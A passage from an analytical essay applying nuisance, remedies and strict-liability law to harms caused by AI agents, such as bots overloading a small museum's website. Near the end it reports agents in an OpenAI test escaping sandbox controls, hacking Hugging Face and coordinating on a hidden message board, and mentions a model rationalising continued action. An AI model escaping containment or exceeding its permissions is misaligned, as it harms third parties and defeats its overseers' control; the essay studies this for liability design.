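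Supporters of the broader view of public nuisance argue that nobody can trace each injury to one company's product, while the public pays for the damage. Opponents reply that almost any product could become a public nuisance, and that companies no longer control products after selling them. The second objection is weaker for many AI agents, because providers run them on their own computers and can change or stop them at any time. The first objection still applies, since nearly everything an agent does affects somebody.

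### Two organs and a hundred wheelbarrows

Small contributions can also add up to a private nuisance. In *Lambton v Mellish* (1894), two rival businesses ran merry-go-rounds near the claimant's house, each with its own organ. Mr Justice Chitty held that if each person knows what the other is doing, and together they cause a nuisance, neither can avoid liability by arguing that his own noise alone would have been tolerable. He ordered both to stop contributing to it.

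He relied on an example from *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873), a case about a blocked passage. One wheelbarrow left on a path may inconvenience nobody, but a hundred may block it. None of the hundred owners can defend himself by saying that his own barrow did no harm.

In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), a judge of the United States District Court for the Northern District of California considered the harm eBay might suffer if other companies' software began searching its site too. Bidder's Edge ran a website that let people search many auction sites at once. To build its database, its software sent eBay 80,000 to 100,000 requests a day. eBay put this at up to 1.53% of the requests it received and 1.10% of the data it transferred. Bidder's Edge put the figures at no more than 1.11% and 0.70%.

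eBay compared this to an army of 100,000 robots a day entering a shop to check its prices. The judge thought the comparison unfair, because the robots would be fewer than two in every hundred customers and nobody would see them. eBay could not link any particular disruption to Bidder's Edge. But if the court allowed these searches, other companies would probably copy them, and together they could slow or crash the site. The judge held that eBay did not have to wait for that to happen, and ordered Bidder's Edge to stop its automated searches until trial unless eBay gave written permission.

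The judge also thought that using even a little of eBay's capacity without permission was an injury. That view is hard to reconcile with *Intel v Hamidi*, in which California's highest court later required some impairment of the computers. The argument about imitators is stronger, provided imitation is likely. Twenty companies each adding 1.5% would add 30% to eBay's traffic.

Imitation on this scale has since become common. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots accounted for about 35% of its page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic, because they often read obscure pages that cost more to serve than popular ones. Small sites have less spare capacity. TechCrunch reported in January 2025 that OpenAI's bot had overwhelmed the website of Triplegangers, a company with seven employees, while trying to copy its large catalogue. Like the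 bots in Weinberg's survey, most of these bots were collecting material in bulk, not carrying out individual tasks.

### A hundred harmless visits

Suppose the small museum's server can answer 100 requests a minute, and its human visitors make 40. Each visiting agent sends one request a minute. Sixty agents cause no trouble, but a sixty-first overloads the server and makes the site unusable for the evening, which does 30 units of harm.

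If 100 agents visit at once, the server receives 140 requests a minute and the site fails. An impact penalty compares this with what would have happened if one agent had done nothing. The server would still have received 139 requests and the site would still have failed, so that agent's penalty is zero. The same is true of each of the other 99, so no value of λ gives any agent a reason to leave.

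With exactly 61 agents, the opposite happens. Any one of them could save the site by leaving, so each faces the full penalty of 30. Together they face penalties of 1,830 for a harm of 30, and if they all leave in response, nobody gets the prices. An agent's marginal contribution, the difference it alone makes, is therefore a poor guide when harm has a threshold. The judges' answer to the wheelbarrow owners avoids this problem by looking at the total first.

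### Dividing the blame

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, studied robots that are harmless alone but cause side effects together. For example, one warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor is no trouble, but several at once block the way for human workers. A central monitor works out the joint penalty, $R(s)$, for a joint state $s$. Their method, RECON, then divides it:

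$$b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(R^* + \epsilon + R(s) - \min_{s'} R(s')\Big), \qquad B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R(s)$$

$R^*$ is the largest possible joint penalty, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The minimum covers the situations $s'$ that differ from $s$ only in something robot $i$ controls, such as the size of its shelf. A robot that could have done more to reduce the harm therefore gets a larger share of the blame, $B_i$.

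The Shapley value, an older method, averages each agent's marginal contribution over every possible order in which the agents could arrive. The three methods give very different results for the museum's website. In the first case below, 100 agents each send one request a minute. In the second, one heavy user sends 41 requests a minute and 40 light users send one each. Human visitors bring the total in the second case to 121.

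| Method | Each of 100 equal agents | Heavy user | Each of 40 light users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| RECON | 0.30 | 1.43 | 0.71 |
| Shapley value | 0.30 | 15.4 | 0.37 |

RECON and the Shapley value both divide the whole harm of 30 among the agents, so they can't all escape blame. But in the second case, RECON assigns the heavy user only twice as much blame as a light user, although the heavy user sends 41 times as many requests. The Shapley value divides blame much more closely in line with each agent's share of the load. However, it can take a lot of computation because it considers every possible group of agents, and 41 agents can form more than two trillion groups. Shortcuts exist when many agents are identical, but Rustagi and Saisubramanian consider the method too slow for problems with hundreds of agents.

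A sharp threshold is also harder than the problems on which they tested RECON. In those problems, each extra robot increased the penalty by less than the one before, but a single robot's choice always made some difference. They ran simulations with up to 100 agents and a trial with two small wheeled robots. Without a penalty, 40% of the states the robots encountered involved side effects. A marginal-contribution method reduced this only to 39%, while a version of RECON that learned to predict blame in new situations reduced it to 10%. An adaptation of the approach in "Be Considerate" did worse than no penalty, at 47%. With only two robots, the joint penalty was small, which made each of them less cautious.

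RECON needs a monitor that can track every robot and can already identify which combinations cause harm. That is realistic in a warehouse with one operator, but no such monitor watches all the agents visiting a museum's website. On the open internet, dividing the harm equally also weakens the deterrent as more agents visit. If 1,000 agents visit instead of 100, each one's share falls from 0.30 to 0.03.

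### Shared limits

For websites, limiting total traffic is simpler than dividing blame after a failure. The museum's server has room for 60 agent requests a minute, so if 100 agents arrive, some can wait. The site's owner is usually in the best position to set the limit, because the owner can measure all the traffic to the server, while each agent can measure only its own. In 2000, eBay published instructions for bots, and the major search engines followed such instructions. Bidder's Edge did not stop when eBay objected. After eBay blocked 169 of the internet addresses it believed the company was using, Bidder's Edge sent its requests through other people's computers.

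A shared limit depends on agents obeying it and not disguising where they come from. The site's owner also has to know how to set one, and a small museum may not. A company that runs thousands of agents can help by counting their visits to each site together rather than agent by agent.

If the site publishes no limit, an agent can estimate how many others are likely to visit and take only its share of the spare capacity. If the site can handle 60 more requests a minute and 100 agents are expected, each should send no more than 0.6 a minute. Looking up three pages would then take about five minutes instead of three, which hardly matters when the task has ten hours to spare.

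The agents will also overload the site if they all wait until three in the morning because it is usually quiet then. If 100 agents instead each choose a random three-minute slot over ten hours, an average of only 0.5 will be visiting at any moment.

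## Should a harmful agent pay, or be stopped?

Suppose an agent's operator ignores the small museum's traffic limit and slows its website every evening. The museum wants the visits to stop, but the operator would rather pay and continue. Judges face the same choice when a claimant proves a continuing nuisance. They can grant an injunction against the activity, or let it continue and award damages for future harm.

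### England's four conditions

*Shelfer v City of London Electric Lighting Co* (1895) shaped the English approach for more than a century. The company's engines shook a nearby public house, and their noise disturbed its tenant, Shelfer. The Court of Appeal granted an injunction, and one judge described when a court could award damages instead. Estates Gazette lists four conditions: the injury to the claimant's rights is small, it can be measured in money, a small payment would be adequate compensation, and an injunction would be oppressive. Few serious nuisances met the first condition, so a company could rarely avoid an injunction by paying damages.

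The UK Supreme Court relaxed this approach in *Coventry v Lawrence* (2014), the case about motor racing near a bungalow. According to Boodle Hatfield's *Rights of light injunctions sent to Coventry?*, Lord Neuberger said courts should consider damages even when a case fails one or more of the four conditions, and weigh other factors such as the public interest. Francis, reviewing how trial judges have applied the decision, explains that an injunction is still the starting point but the outcome depends on all the relevant circumstances. The law firm Nabarro, in a piece also titled *Coventry v Lawrence*, expected fewer injunctions as a result.

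The judges disagreed about how readily courts should award damages instead of stopping the activity. Lord Sumption thought damages might become the normal remedy, particularly where the activity had planning permission. Lord Mance replied that most people value peace at home for reasons that have little to do with money. The change seems to have helped trespassers less, since Estates Gazette reports a later decision that there was no justification for letting a trespasser continue in return for payment.

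*An unduly moralistic approach to disputes* points out that injunctions and damages can each serve as a principled remedy or as a compromise. A large award of damages can express the full value of a wrong and deter a repeat, while an injunction can start a negotiation, because the claimant may agree not to enforce it in return for payment.

### A cement works and a feedlot

New York's courts used to be stricter than England's. In 1913 the state's highest court restored an injunction against a pulp mill that polluted a stream beside a farm. The mill had cost more than a million dollars and the farmer's loss was small, but the court refused to weigh his loss against the mill's.

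Judge Bergan's opinion in *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970) abandoned that rule. Dirt, smoke and vibration from a cement plant near Albany had damaged the neighbours' land. The company had invested more than 45 million dollars in the plant and employed over 300 people there. The trial court put the permanent damage to all seven plaintiffs at 185,000 dollars, about 0.4% of the investment.

None of the judges wanted to close the plant at once. One option was to give the company 18 months to stop the nuisance. The majority rejected this because nobody could promise a technical solution by then and the research depended on the whole industry. They also noted that the threat of closure would pressure the company to settle. Instead, they ordered an injunction that would end once the company paid permanent damages. The payment would cover all past and future harm, and later buyers of the land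 could not sue over it.

Judge Jasen, dissenting, called this "licensing a continuing wrong". He argued that the company would have no incentive to reduce the dust once it had paid, and that the dust endangered the health of people who were not in court. Bergan thought the risk of paying would spur cement makers to do research. That is plausible for plants that nobody has sued yet, but Jasen was right about this one, because after a single payment for all future dust, each further ton costs the company nothing.

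Two years later, Vice Chief Justice Cameron's opinion in *Spur Industries, Inc. v. Del E. Webb Development Co* (1972) required the winner to pay the loser. Spur ran a cattle feedlot in farming country west of Phoenix, Arizona, where others had begun feeding cattle in 1956. In 1959 the developer Del Webb bought about 20,000 acres of nearby farmland at $750 an acre and began to build Sun City, whose residents included many older people. The houses and the feedlot both spread until only a few hundred feet separated them. Spur's 20,000 to 30,000 cattle could produce a million pounds of wet manure a day. Webb sued, claiming that the flies and the smell had made more than 1,300 plots unfit to sell for housing.

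The court upheld an injunction against the feedlot to protect the residents, who were not parties to the case. But it required Webb to pay Spur's reasonable costs of moving or closing, because Webb had taken advantage of cheap rural land and had foreseeably brought people to the nuisance. The court would have refused the injunction if Webb had been the only one harmed.

Cameron limited the decision to developers who bring people into a farming or industrial area. In a follow-up case, Cameron (1973), the court considered whether Webb must also cover Spur's liability to other property owners. One judge objected, warning that anyone operating a nuisance might be "guaranteed economic protection" against neighbours who sued.

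### Four rules for one quarrel

The cases become easier to compare if we separate two decisions that a court makes. It decides who has the entitlement, such as a right to make smoke or a right to clean air, and it decides how to protect that entitlement. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, drew this distinction. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take it without consent if they pay a price that a court or another public body sets. In a dispute over pollution, this gives four possibilities:

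| Rule | Who has the entitlement | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The neighbour, under a property rule | The pollution stops unless the neighbour agrees to it | *Shelfer* |
| 2 | The neighbour, under a liability rule | The polluter may continue but must pay damages | *Boomer* |
| 3 | The polluter, under a property rule | The pollution continues unless the polluter agrees to stop | The Florida hotel that shaded its neighbour's pool |
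| 4 | The polluter, under a liability rule | The neighbour may stop the pollution by paying compensation | *Spur* |

Earlier writers had discussed only the first three. Calabresi and Melamed found the fourth by filling the gap in the pattern, and thought courts would seldom be able to apply it. The Arizona court had already applied it a month before their article appeared in April 1972.

"Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" uses a town park to explain why the law doesn't leave every price to the holder of the right. Each of 100,000 citizens would pay 100 dollars for the park, or 10 million dollars in all. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who each value their plot at 8,000 dollars, or 8 million in all. Everyone could gain from a sale, but each owner has a reason to hold out for more, and if they ask for over 10,000 dollars on average, there will be no park. Some citizens may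 also pretend not to want the park and hope that others will pay for it. A public body can avoid both problems by setting the price. But if an owner truly values a plot at 12,000 dollars, they may then lose it for less.

Calabresi and Melamed favoured liability rules mainly where bargaining is expensive and nobody knows which side could avoid the harm at lower cost. According to *Optional Law in Property*, many later economists have disputed their view that property rules are more efficient when bargaining is cheap. Some property scholars still defend property rules as the default.

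### Bargaining with the museum

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that if bargaining cost nothing, the choice of legal rule would affect who pays but not what happens. His argument treats harm as reciprocal. In *Sturges v Bridgman*, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor, but stopping the machinery would harm the confectioner, so Coase saw the economic question as which harm would be worse.

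In one of his examples, a rancher's third steer would eat 3 dollars' worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable for the damage, keeping the steer costs 3 dollars. If the rancher isn't liable, the farmer will offer up to 3 dollars to have the steer removed, so the rancher gives up that sum by keeping it. Either way, the rancher keeps the steer only if it earns more than 3 dollars after other costs. The liability rule therefore affects how much money each of them ends up with, but not how many cattle the rancher keeps.

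The same reasoning applies to the employee who wants a table of museum prices. Rapid requests cost the small museum 30. Slower requests cost the employee 10 in case A, where the table is needed tomorrow, and 50 in case B, where it is needed for a board meeting this evening.

| Who has the entitlement | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| The museum may insist on slow visits | Slow, and nobody pays | Fast, and the user pays the museum between 30 and 50 |
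| The user may send the agent fast | Slow, and the museum pays the user between 10 and 30 | Fast, and nobody pays |

In case B, a deal between the user and the museum creates a total gain of 20 compared with the agent going slowly. At a price of 40, each side gains 10.

Coase knew that real bargains have costs. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that both sides keep to it. If this costs more than 20, there will be no deal, and the result will depend on who has the entitlement. If the agent needs the museum's permission, it will go slowly in case B, although going fast would have been worth 20 more overall. If the user has the entitlement, the agent will go fast in case A, which also wastes 20. The cost can exceed 20 simply because it is evening and nobody at the museum is reading email.

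When only one side can bargain cheaply, Calabresi and Melamed would give the entitlement to the other side, unless a court is sure who can avoid the harm more cheaply. If that choice is wrong, the side that can bargain will buy the entitlement. This rule favours the museum, because the agent knows which sites it is about to visit and can send each one an offer. The museum doesn't know which agents will arrive tonight, so it can't pay them in advance to slow down.

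An entitlement for users would also invite extortion. Coase recognised that a rancher might threaten to keep a larger herd to extract a larger payment, but he regarded such threats as preliminary manoeuvres that would not affect the eventual outcome. That is harder to accept for software, because anyone could run a thousand agents at almost no cost and offer to withdraw them for a fee.

### Penalties, constraints and requests

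These legal categories fit some familiar designs for AI agents. An impact penalty resembles a liability rule, because the agent may cause the harm if the task's reward exceeds the penalty. A hard constraint resembles a property rule, because it rules out an action regardless of the reward. A request for permission is an attempt to bargain. Leaving third parties out of the reward function resembles Calabresi and Melamed's third rule, under which neighbours must persuade the polluter to stop.

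Many designs combine a penalty with a limit. In constrained optimisation, the designer sets a maximum amount of harm, $d$, and the agent does as well as it can within it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t h_t\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the agent's policy, $r_t$ is the task reward at step $t$, $h_t$ is the harm to others at that step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. A common way to solve such a problem is to apply a penalty λ per unit of harm, raising it while harm exceeds the limit and lowering it while harm is below the limit. This finds the penalty for whatever limit the designer chooses. To make the agent go slowly, the penalty must exceed 1/3 in case A and 5/3 in case B.

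The limit in this formula applies to the average, so it protects the museum less than an injunction would. If $d$ is 5 and rapid requests do 30 units of harm, an agent can go fast on one evening in six, because 30/6 is 5. On that evening, the museum's site is as slow as it would be with no limit. A designer who wants to protect the museum every evening must apply the limit to each visit. The same problem arises with Overman and Bayati's method, which adjusts λ to reach a tolerable long-run rate of violations.

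Saisubramanian and colleagues have also proposed a method that puts the task first. The agent computes the highest expected reward it could earn from the task, $V^*$. The designer lets it give up to a fixed amount of that reward, called the slack, δ. Among all policies that earn at least $V^* - \delta$, the agent chooses the one with the least severe side effects.

In both museum cases, the task is worth 100 to the user if the agent goes fast. A slack of 20 means the user must get at least 80. In case A, the agent goes slowly because the user still gets 90. In case B, going slowly would leave the user with only 50, so the agent goes fast. It would do the same if going fast did 3,000 units of harm instead of 30, because the slack limits only the user's loss. This is reasonable for puddles and scuffed walls, and it spares the designer from having to assign a value to them, but severe harms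 need a separate limit.

### When a penalty can replace a ban

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) proves when a large enough penalty can have the same effect as a hard constraint. In its small simulated world, a neural network can bring water to thirsty people or do a task of its own. Serving someone earns 3 points, and neglecting them carries a fixed penalty, $c$, so the network scores higher by neglecting people whenever its own task earns more than 3 + $c$. Even a penalty of 1,000 fails when the task earns more than 1,003.

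If there is no upper limit on what the agent could gain from a forbidden action, then no fixed penalty is enough. But if the values of all its actions lie between −$M$ and $M$, a fixed penalty keeps every choice within the permitted set exactly when

$$c > 2M$$

In the worst case, the best permitted action is worth −$M$ and a forbidden one is worth $M$. The penalty $c$ reduces the forbidden action's value to $M - c$, which is below −$M$ only if $c$ is greater than 2$M$; at exactly 2$M$, the two actions tie. For an agent whose actions are worth between −100 and 100, the penalty must exceed 200.

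An ordinary impact penalty grows with the harm. Suppose the least harmful forbidden action does 0.5 units of harm. To guarantee a penalty above 200, the weight λ would have to exceed 400. A polite visit that does 0.1 units of harm would then carry a penalty of more than 40, and the agent would never collect prices from 300 museums. A single λ can't both forbid some actions absolutely and set sensible penalties for the rest.

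Balogh prefers a veto, which removes forbidden actions before the agent compares the others. The veto can also be a scoring rule that places every permitted action between 1 and 2 and every forbidden one between 0 and 1. The essential feature is strict priority, where the agent checks whether an action is permitted before considering its value.

A veto also has to account for later steps. In one of Balogh's situations, the only water is poisoned and the network has two steps left to help someone. If it does its own task first, it harms nobody immediately but has only harmful options left, so it needs to replace the water straight away. Similarly, an agent that does nothing until five minutes before the board meeting has to choose between a late table and an overloaded website. When every action fails Balogh's test, the veto permits only the least harmful ones.

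In experiments that combined this water world with a simple speech task, networks with the veto and related protections caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But the world was small enough for Balogh to define every kind of harm in advance. The proof about penalties also assumes that the set of permitted actions is already defined, and defining it is the hard part outside a simulation.

### Nobody receives the penalty

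Unlike liability rules, impact penalties do not compensate the victim. Damages can both deter harm and compensate those who suffer it, as when a court orders a cement company to pay its neighbours 185,000 dollars. When a training program subtracts 30 from an agent's reward, future agents may become more careful, but the museum still bears its whole loss.

Balogh's experiments include the opposite case. In one arrangement, a supervising network corrected the learner's mistakes and brought the thirsty person water itself, while the learner kept the points from its own task. The learner did not learn to bring the water. In another, the supervisor served the person but also ended the learner's run, so the mistake earned nothing, and that learner soon stopped making such mistakes. Someone who quietly repairs everything an agent breaks may likewise protect third parties without improving the agent.

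An operator who wants to repair the harm has to arrange for the museum to be paid. If the operator pays the museum 30 and subtracts that sum from the agent's reward, the agent needs no further penalty for the same harm. With a second penalty of 30, going fast in case B would be worth 100 − 30 − 30 = 40 to the agent, so it would go slowly for 50, even though going fast and compensating the museum would leave the user with 70. The conditional order in *Boomer* suggests another arrangement, in which the agent stays away from the museum's site after an outage until its operator has settled with the museum.

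Hard constraints also differ from property rules when the protected party can't waive them. A landowner who wins an injunction can choose not to enforce it, and may accept payment for doing so. But an agent with a rule against entering members' areas and no way to accept permission must stay out even if the museum would welcome the visit. Calabresi and Melamed have a third category, inalienable entitlements, which the law doesn't allow people to sell. Their example is a ban on selling oneself into slavery. Few of the things an agent might touch deserve such strict protection, so most hard constraints should have an exception for consent from the right person.

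### What to price and what to forbid

Robert Cooter, a legal economist, asked in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) when the law should charge for conduct and when it should forbid it. According to *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of the article in the magazine *Regulation*, Cooter defined a price as money due for doing what is permitted and a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden. A price rises gradually with the amount of harm, while a sanction imposes the full penalty for even a small violation. People therefore respond to the size of a price, but with a sanction they respond mainly to where the law draws the line.

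Whether a harmful agent should pay or be stopped depends on what officials can find out. If they can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity would be best overall, they should set a price. If they know roughly what proper behaviour is but can't measure each harm, they should set a limit and impose a sanction for crossing it.

Suppose three-quarters of museum errands are like case A and the rest are like case B. The total value to the user and the museum is 90 for going slowly in case A, 50 for going slowly in case B, and 70 for going fast in either. A speed limit makes the agent always go slowly, for an average of 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80. With an accurate price for harm, the agent goes slowly in case A and fast in case B, for an average of 85. If the agent doesn't notice the harm, it always goes fast, for an average of 70. If it measures the harm correctly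 with probability $p$ and otherwise misses it, the average under a price is 70 + 15$p$, which is better than the speed limit only if $p$ is above 2/3.

An agent can often measure delays because it sees the site's pages load more slowly. It knows much less about the harm of reading a confidential page, but it can easily recognise the login screen. Under Cooter's test, the designer should therefore put a price on mild delays and forbid unauthorised entry.

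Calabresi and Melamed reached a similar conclusion by asking why the law doesn't simply charge thieves for what they steal. A stolen ring may be worth far more to its owner than its market value, so a thief's willingness to pay the market value doesn't show that the theft was worthwhile. A thief also knows in advance what to take and from whom, and could have made an offer, whereas a driver can't negotiate with the unknown person who may step into the road next month. For this reason, the law generally makes drivers pay for accidents but punishes thieves beyond the value of what they took.

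An agent planning to enter a members' area with someone else's password is like the thief. It knows whose site it is and can ask for access, so an offer to pay afterwards should not excuse it. An agent that unexpectedly slows an unfamiliar server is more like the driver. But charging for harm fails when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for, so some scholars would add punitive damages for catastrophic risks.

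### A dock in a storm

Sometimes asking permission is impossible and waiting would do terrible harm. In *Ploof v Putnam* (Vermont, 1908), a sudden storm caught a family sailing on Lake Champlain, and they tied their boat to a private dock. The dock owner's employee untied it. The waves drove the boat ashore, wrecking it and injuring the people on board. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity could justify mooring without permission. In such an emergency, the owner loses the usual right to turn a trespasser away, so the family could sue the owner for what the employee had done.

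*Vincent v Lake Erie Transportation Co* (Minnesota, 1910) concerned whether a shipowner must pay for damage caused by a prudent decision. A steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore out. The waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 in damage. The court agreed that staying was prudent, but held the owner liable because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by putting the dock at risk. The owner would have owed nothing if the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock, beyond anyone's control. Justice Lewis dissented because he thought the damage was an accident, since the crew had moored lawfully and taken due care.

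Together, the two cases replace a property rule with a liability rule while the danger lasts. The dock owner can't refuse the use of the dock, but doesn't have to bear the cost of someone else's emergency. A designer could give an agent a similar exception. The agent might cross a boundary without permission if a person faced serious and immediate harm, nobody with authority could answer in time, and no less intrusive action would work. It would then tell the owner what it had done, so that its operator could pay.

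The exception is risky because an agent might persuade itself that an ordinary deadline is an emergency, much as Mythos 5 lowered its estimate that a target was real when asked why it was proceeding. The English Court of Appeal had the same worry about people in *Southwark v Williams* (1971), when it refused to let homeless families rely on necessity to occupy empty council houses. Lord Denning feared that otherwise no one's house would be safe. So software that the agent doesn't control, or a person if there is time, should confirm that the emergency is real.

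The hospital in the earlier example, which urgently needed information about a poison from the small museum's site, would meet the conditions and would have to compensate the museum for any outage. A board that wants its table of ticket prices before a meeting would not meet them, even though it would gain 50 and the museum would lose only 30. The board would have to get the museum's agreement or wait.

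## Who answers for effects nobody foresaw?

The shipowner in Duluth had to pay for the damaged dock because the crew had knowingly put it at risk. Many accidents involve no such decision. Suppose the agent collecting ticket prices visits a museum's website slowly, obeys every published limit, and still corrupts the museum's records by triggering an unknown software fault. Under negligence law, the operator pays only if a careful operator would have acted differently. Under strict liability, the operator pays even after taking every reasonable precaution.

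### A reservoir above a mine

*Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) is the best-known English case on strict liability. As UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) recounts, Rylands owned a cotton mill and had a reservoir built over disused mine shafts. Neither he nor Fletcher, who ran a coal mine nearby, knew that the shafts connected to the mine. Water escaped into the mine twice, and Fletcher had to close it.

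Mr Justice Blackburn held that people who bring onto their land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the natural consequences if it does escape, however careful they were. The House of Lords agreed, but confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. Judges had reason to worry about reservoirs, because two had recently burst, killing more than 300 people in total.

Later judges narrowed the rule. In *Cambridge Water Company v. Eastern Counties Leather PLC* (1993), workers at a tannery had regularly spilled small amounts of solvent on the floor. The solvent seeped about 50 metres down into the chalk, then drifted with the groundwater to a borehole 1.3 miles away. The water company that owned the borehole had to stop using it, and won more than £1 million in the Court of Appeal. The House of Lords reversed that decision because, when the spills took place, nobody at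 the tannery could reasonably have foreseen that they would pollute drinking water. A supervisor could have foreseen only that fumes from a large spill might overcome someone.

On Lord Goff's reading of the rule, a defendant is liable only for a type of damage it could have foreseen, but it need not have foreseen the escape that caused the damage. He also refused to treat the tannery's storage of solvents as an ordinary use of land just because it was common among tanneries. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not call a dangerous practice ordinary just because its competitors do the same.

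Solvent was still leaking towards the borehole when the case reached the House of Lords, and by then everyone knew the danger. Lord Goff held that this knowledge did not make the tannery strictly liable for later damage, because it could no longer control the solvent. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't get them back either, so it needs to judge the danger beforehand.

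In *Transco PLC v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), a council's water pipe leaked at a block of 66 flats. An embankment collapsed, leaving a gas main unsupported, and the gas company, Transco, spent £93,681 making it safe. The House of Lords decided that the council did not have to reimburse Transco, because piping water to flats is routine. Lord Bingham held that the rule covers only an "extraordinary and unusual" use of land that creates an exceptionally high risk if something escapes, however unlikely the escape may seem.

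Lord Hoffmann listed other limits. The rule doesn't cover personal injury, and it generally excludes damage caused by vandals, freak weather or works that Parliament has authorised. Counsel could not find one reported claim that had succeeded under it since the Second World War. He concluded that generations of legal effort had "brought forth a mouse". *Insurance between neighbours*, an academic article, highlights his point that property owners commonly insure against damage. He thought this should guide courts in deciding which uses of land attract strict liability.

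Although English judges seldom apply the rule, it suggests a sensible way to divide risk for AI agents. If an operator gives an agent an unusual and dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, the operator should answer for break-ins even if they happen in a way nobody imagined. An agent that looks up opening hours is more like domestic plumbing, and its operator should usually answer only for carelessness.

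### Dynamite and reasonable care

American courts developed a broader rule, which does not depend on anything escaping from the defendant's land. The Second Restatement of Torts imposes strict liability for harm from "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. It tells courts to consider six factors:

- how high the risk of harm is
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
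- how common the activity is
- whether the activity suits the place
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The Third Restatement reduces these to two requirements. The activity must be uncommon, and it must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The word "physical" could exclude an AI agent that copies confidential data without damaging anything.

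Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that advanced AI belongs in this category, alongside dynamite and nuclear waste. Ryan Calo, a law professor interviewed in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks American courts are unlikely to agree under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Usefulness alone can't settle the matter, because dynamite is in the category even though builders need it for tunnels. Much depends on whether reasonable care is enough to prevent harm. If good engineering can reliably contain a dangerous agent, the threat of a negligence claim already gives the operator a reason to do that engineering. If even the best containment sometimes fails, a careful operator would owe nothing under negligence law, and outsiders would bear the loss.

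### The agents that left the test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, mostly running on an unreleased research model, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They were looking for ways to pass the test and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

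In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct on OpenAI's premises. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the investigators found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems.

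It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI should have foreseen. The agents exploited flaws that were new to the companies involved. But by OpenAI's account, one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests. The people leading the response didn't know about the message board or understand how far the agents were cooperating.

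In September a public interest law group sued OpenAI in a California state court. The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to restrain them (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). It argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

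### What a court might do

*Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs*, a barrister's analysis, considers how English law would treat the incident if both companies were English. (A sandbox is an isolated environment for testing software.) Negligence is the natural starting point. OpenAI might avoid liability if it could not reasonably have known about the flaw in its own system, much as Rylands did not know where the old shafts led. A second escape would be harder to excuse, because after this incident and the ones at Anthropic, both companies know what their agents can do. The warnings in May and early July weaken the excuse even for the first escape.

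Hugging Face might also claim trespass to goods. An English court recently held Saudi Arabia liable in trespass for deliberately infecting a critic's phones with spyware. But the barrister knows of no case about someone who entered a database unintentionally. OpenAI intended to run the test but not to enter Hugging Face's servers, and the agents that selected the target are not legal persons.

The barrister also considers whether judges might revive *Rylands*. Escaped agents fit Blackburn's description well, and AI's inner workings are so obscure that a victim may struggle to prove what went wrong. But UK Human Rights Blog considers an extension unlikely, since most known incidents could support a negligence claim. An extension would also go against Lord Goff's view in *Cambridge Water* that Parliament was better placed than judges to impose strict liability for high-risk operations, because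 a statute can identify them in advance. Judges would also have to extend the rule from land to computers.

Product liability law would not help Hugging Face much either. The UK's Consumer Protection Act does not cover software. A new EU directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes defendants disclose evidence when a claim is plausible, but it protects consumers, not businesses.

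American lawyers also expect negligence to be the main route. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that claimants may find it easier to show that break-ins were foreseeable if they become more common. The federal anti-hacking law, by contrast, requires intent. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan proposes changing negligence law so that if a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the company was careless. This would make it easier for victims to sue over systems they can't inspect, without making companies pay for every accident.

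### Too many careful visits

A designer training an agent can penalize it for harm it causes, which resembles strict liability, or for careless decisions whatever their outcome, which resembles negligence. The match with negligence is imperfect because nobody can sue over carelessness that hurts no one.

The economist Steven Shavell compared the two legal rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Both can give people a reason to take proper care. But under negligence, people who take proper care don't pay for the harm they still cause, so they may do too much of the activity. Strict liability makes them pay for that harm, which gives them a reason to do less.

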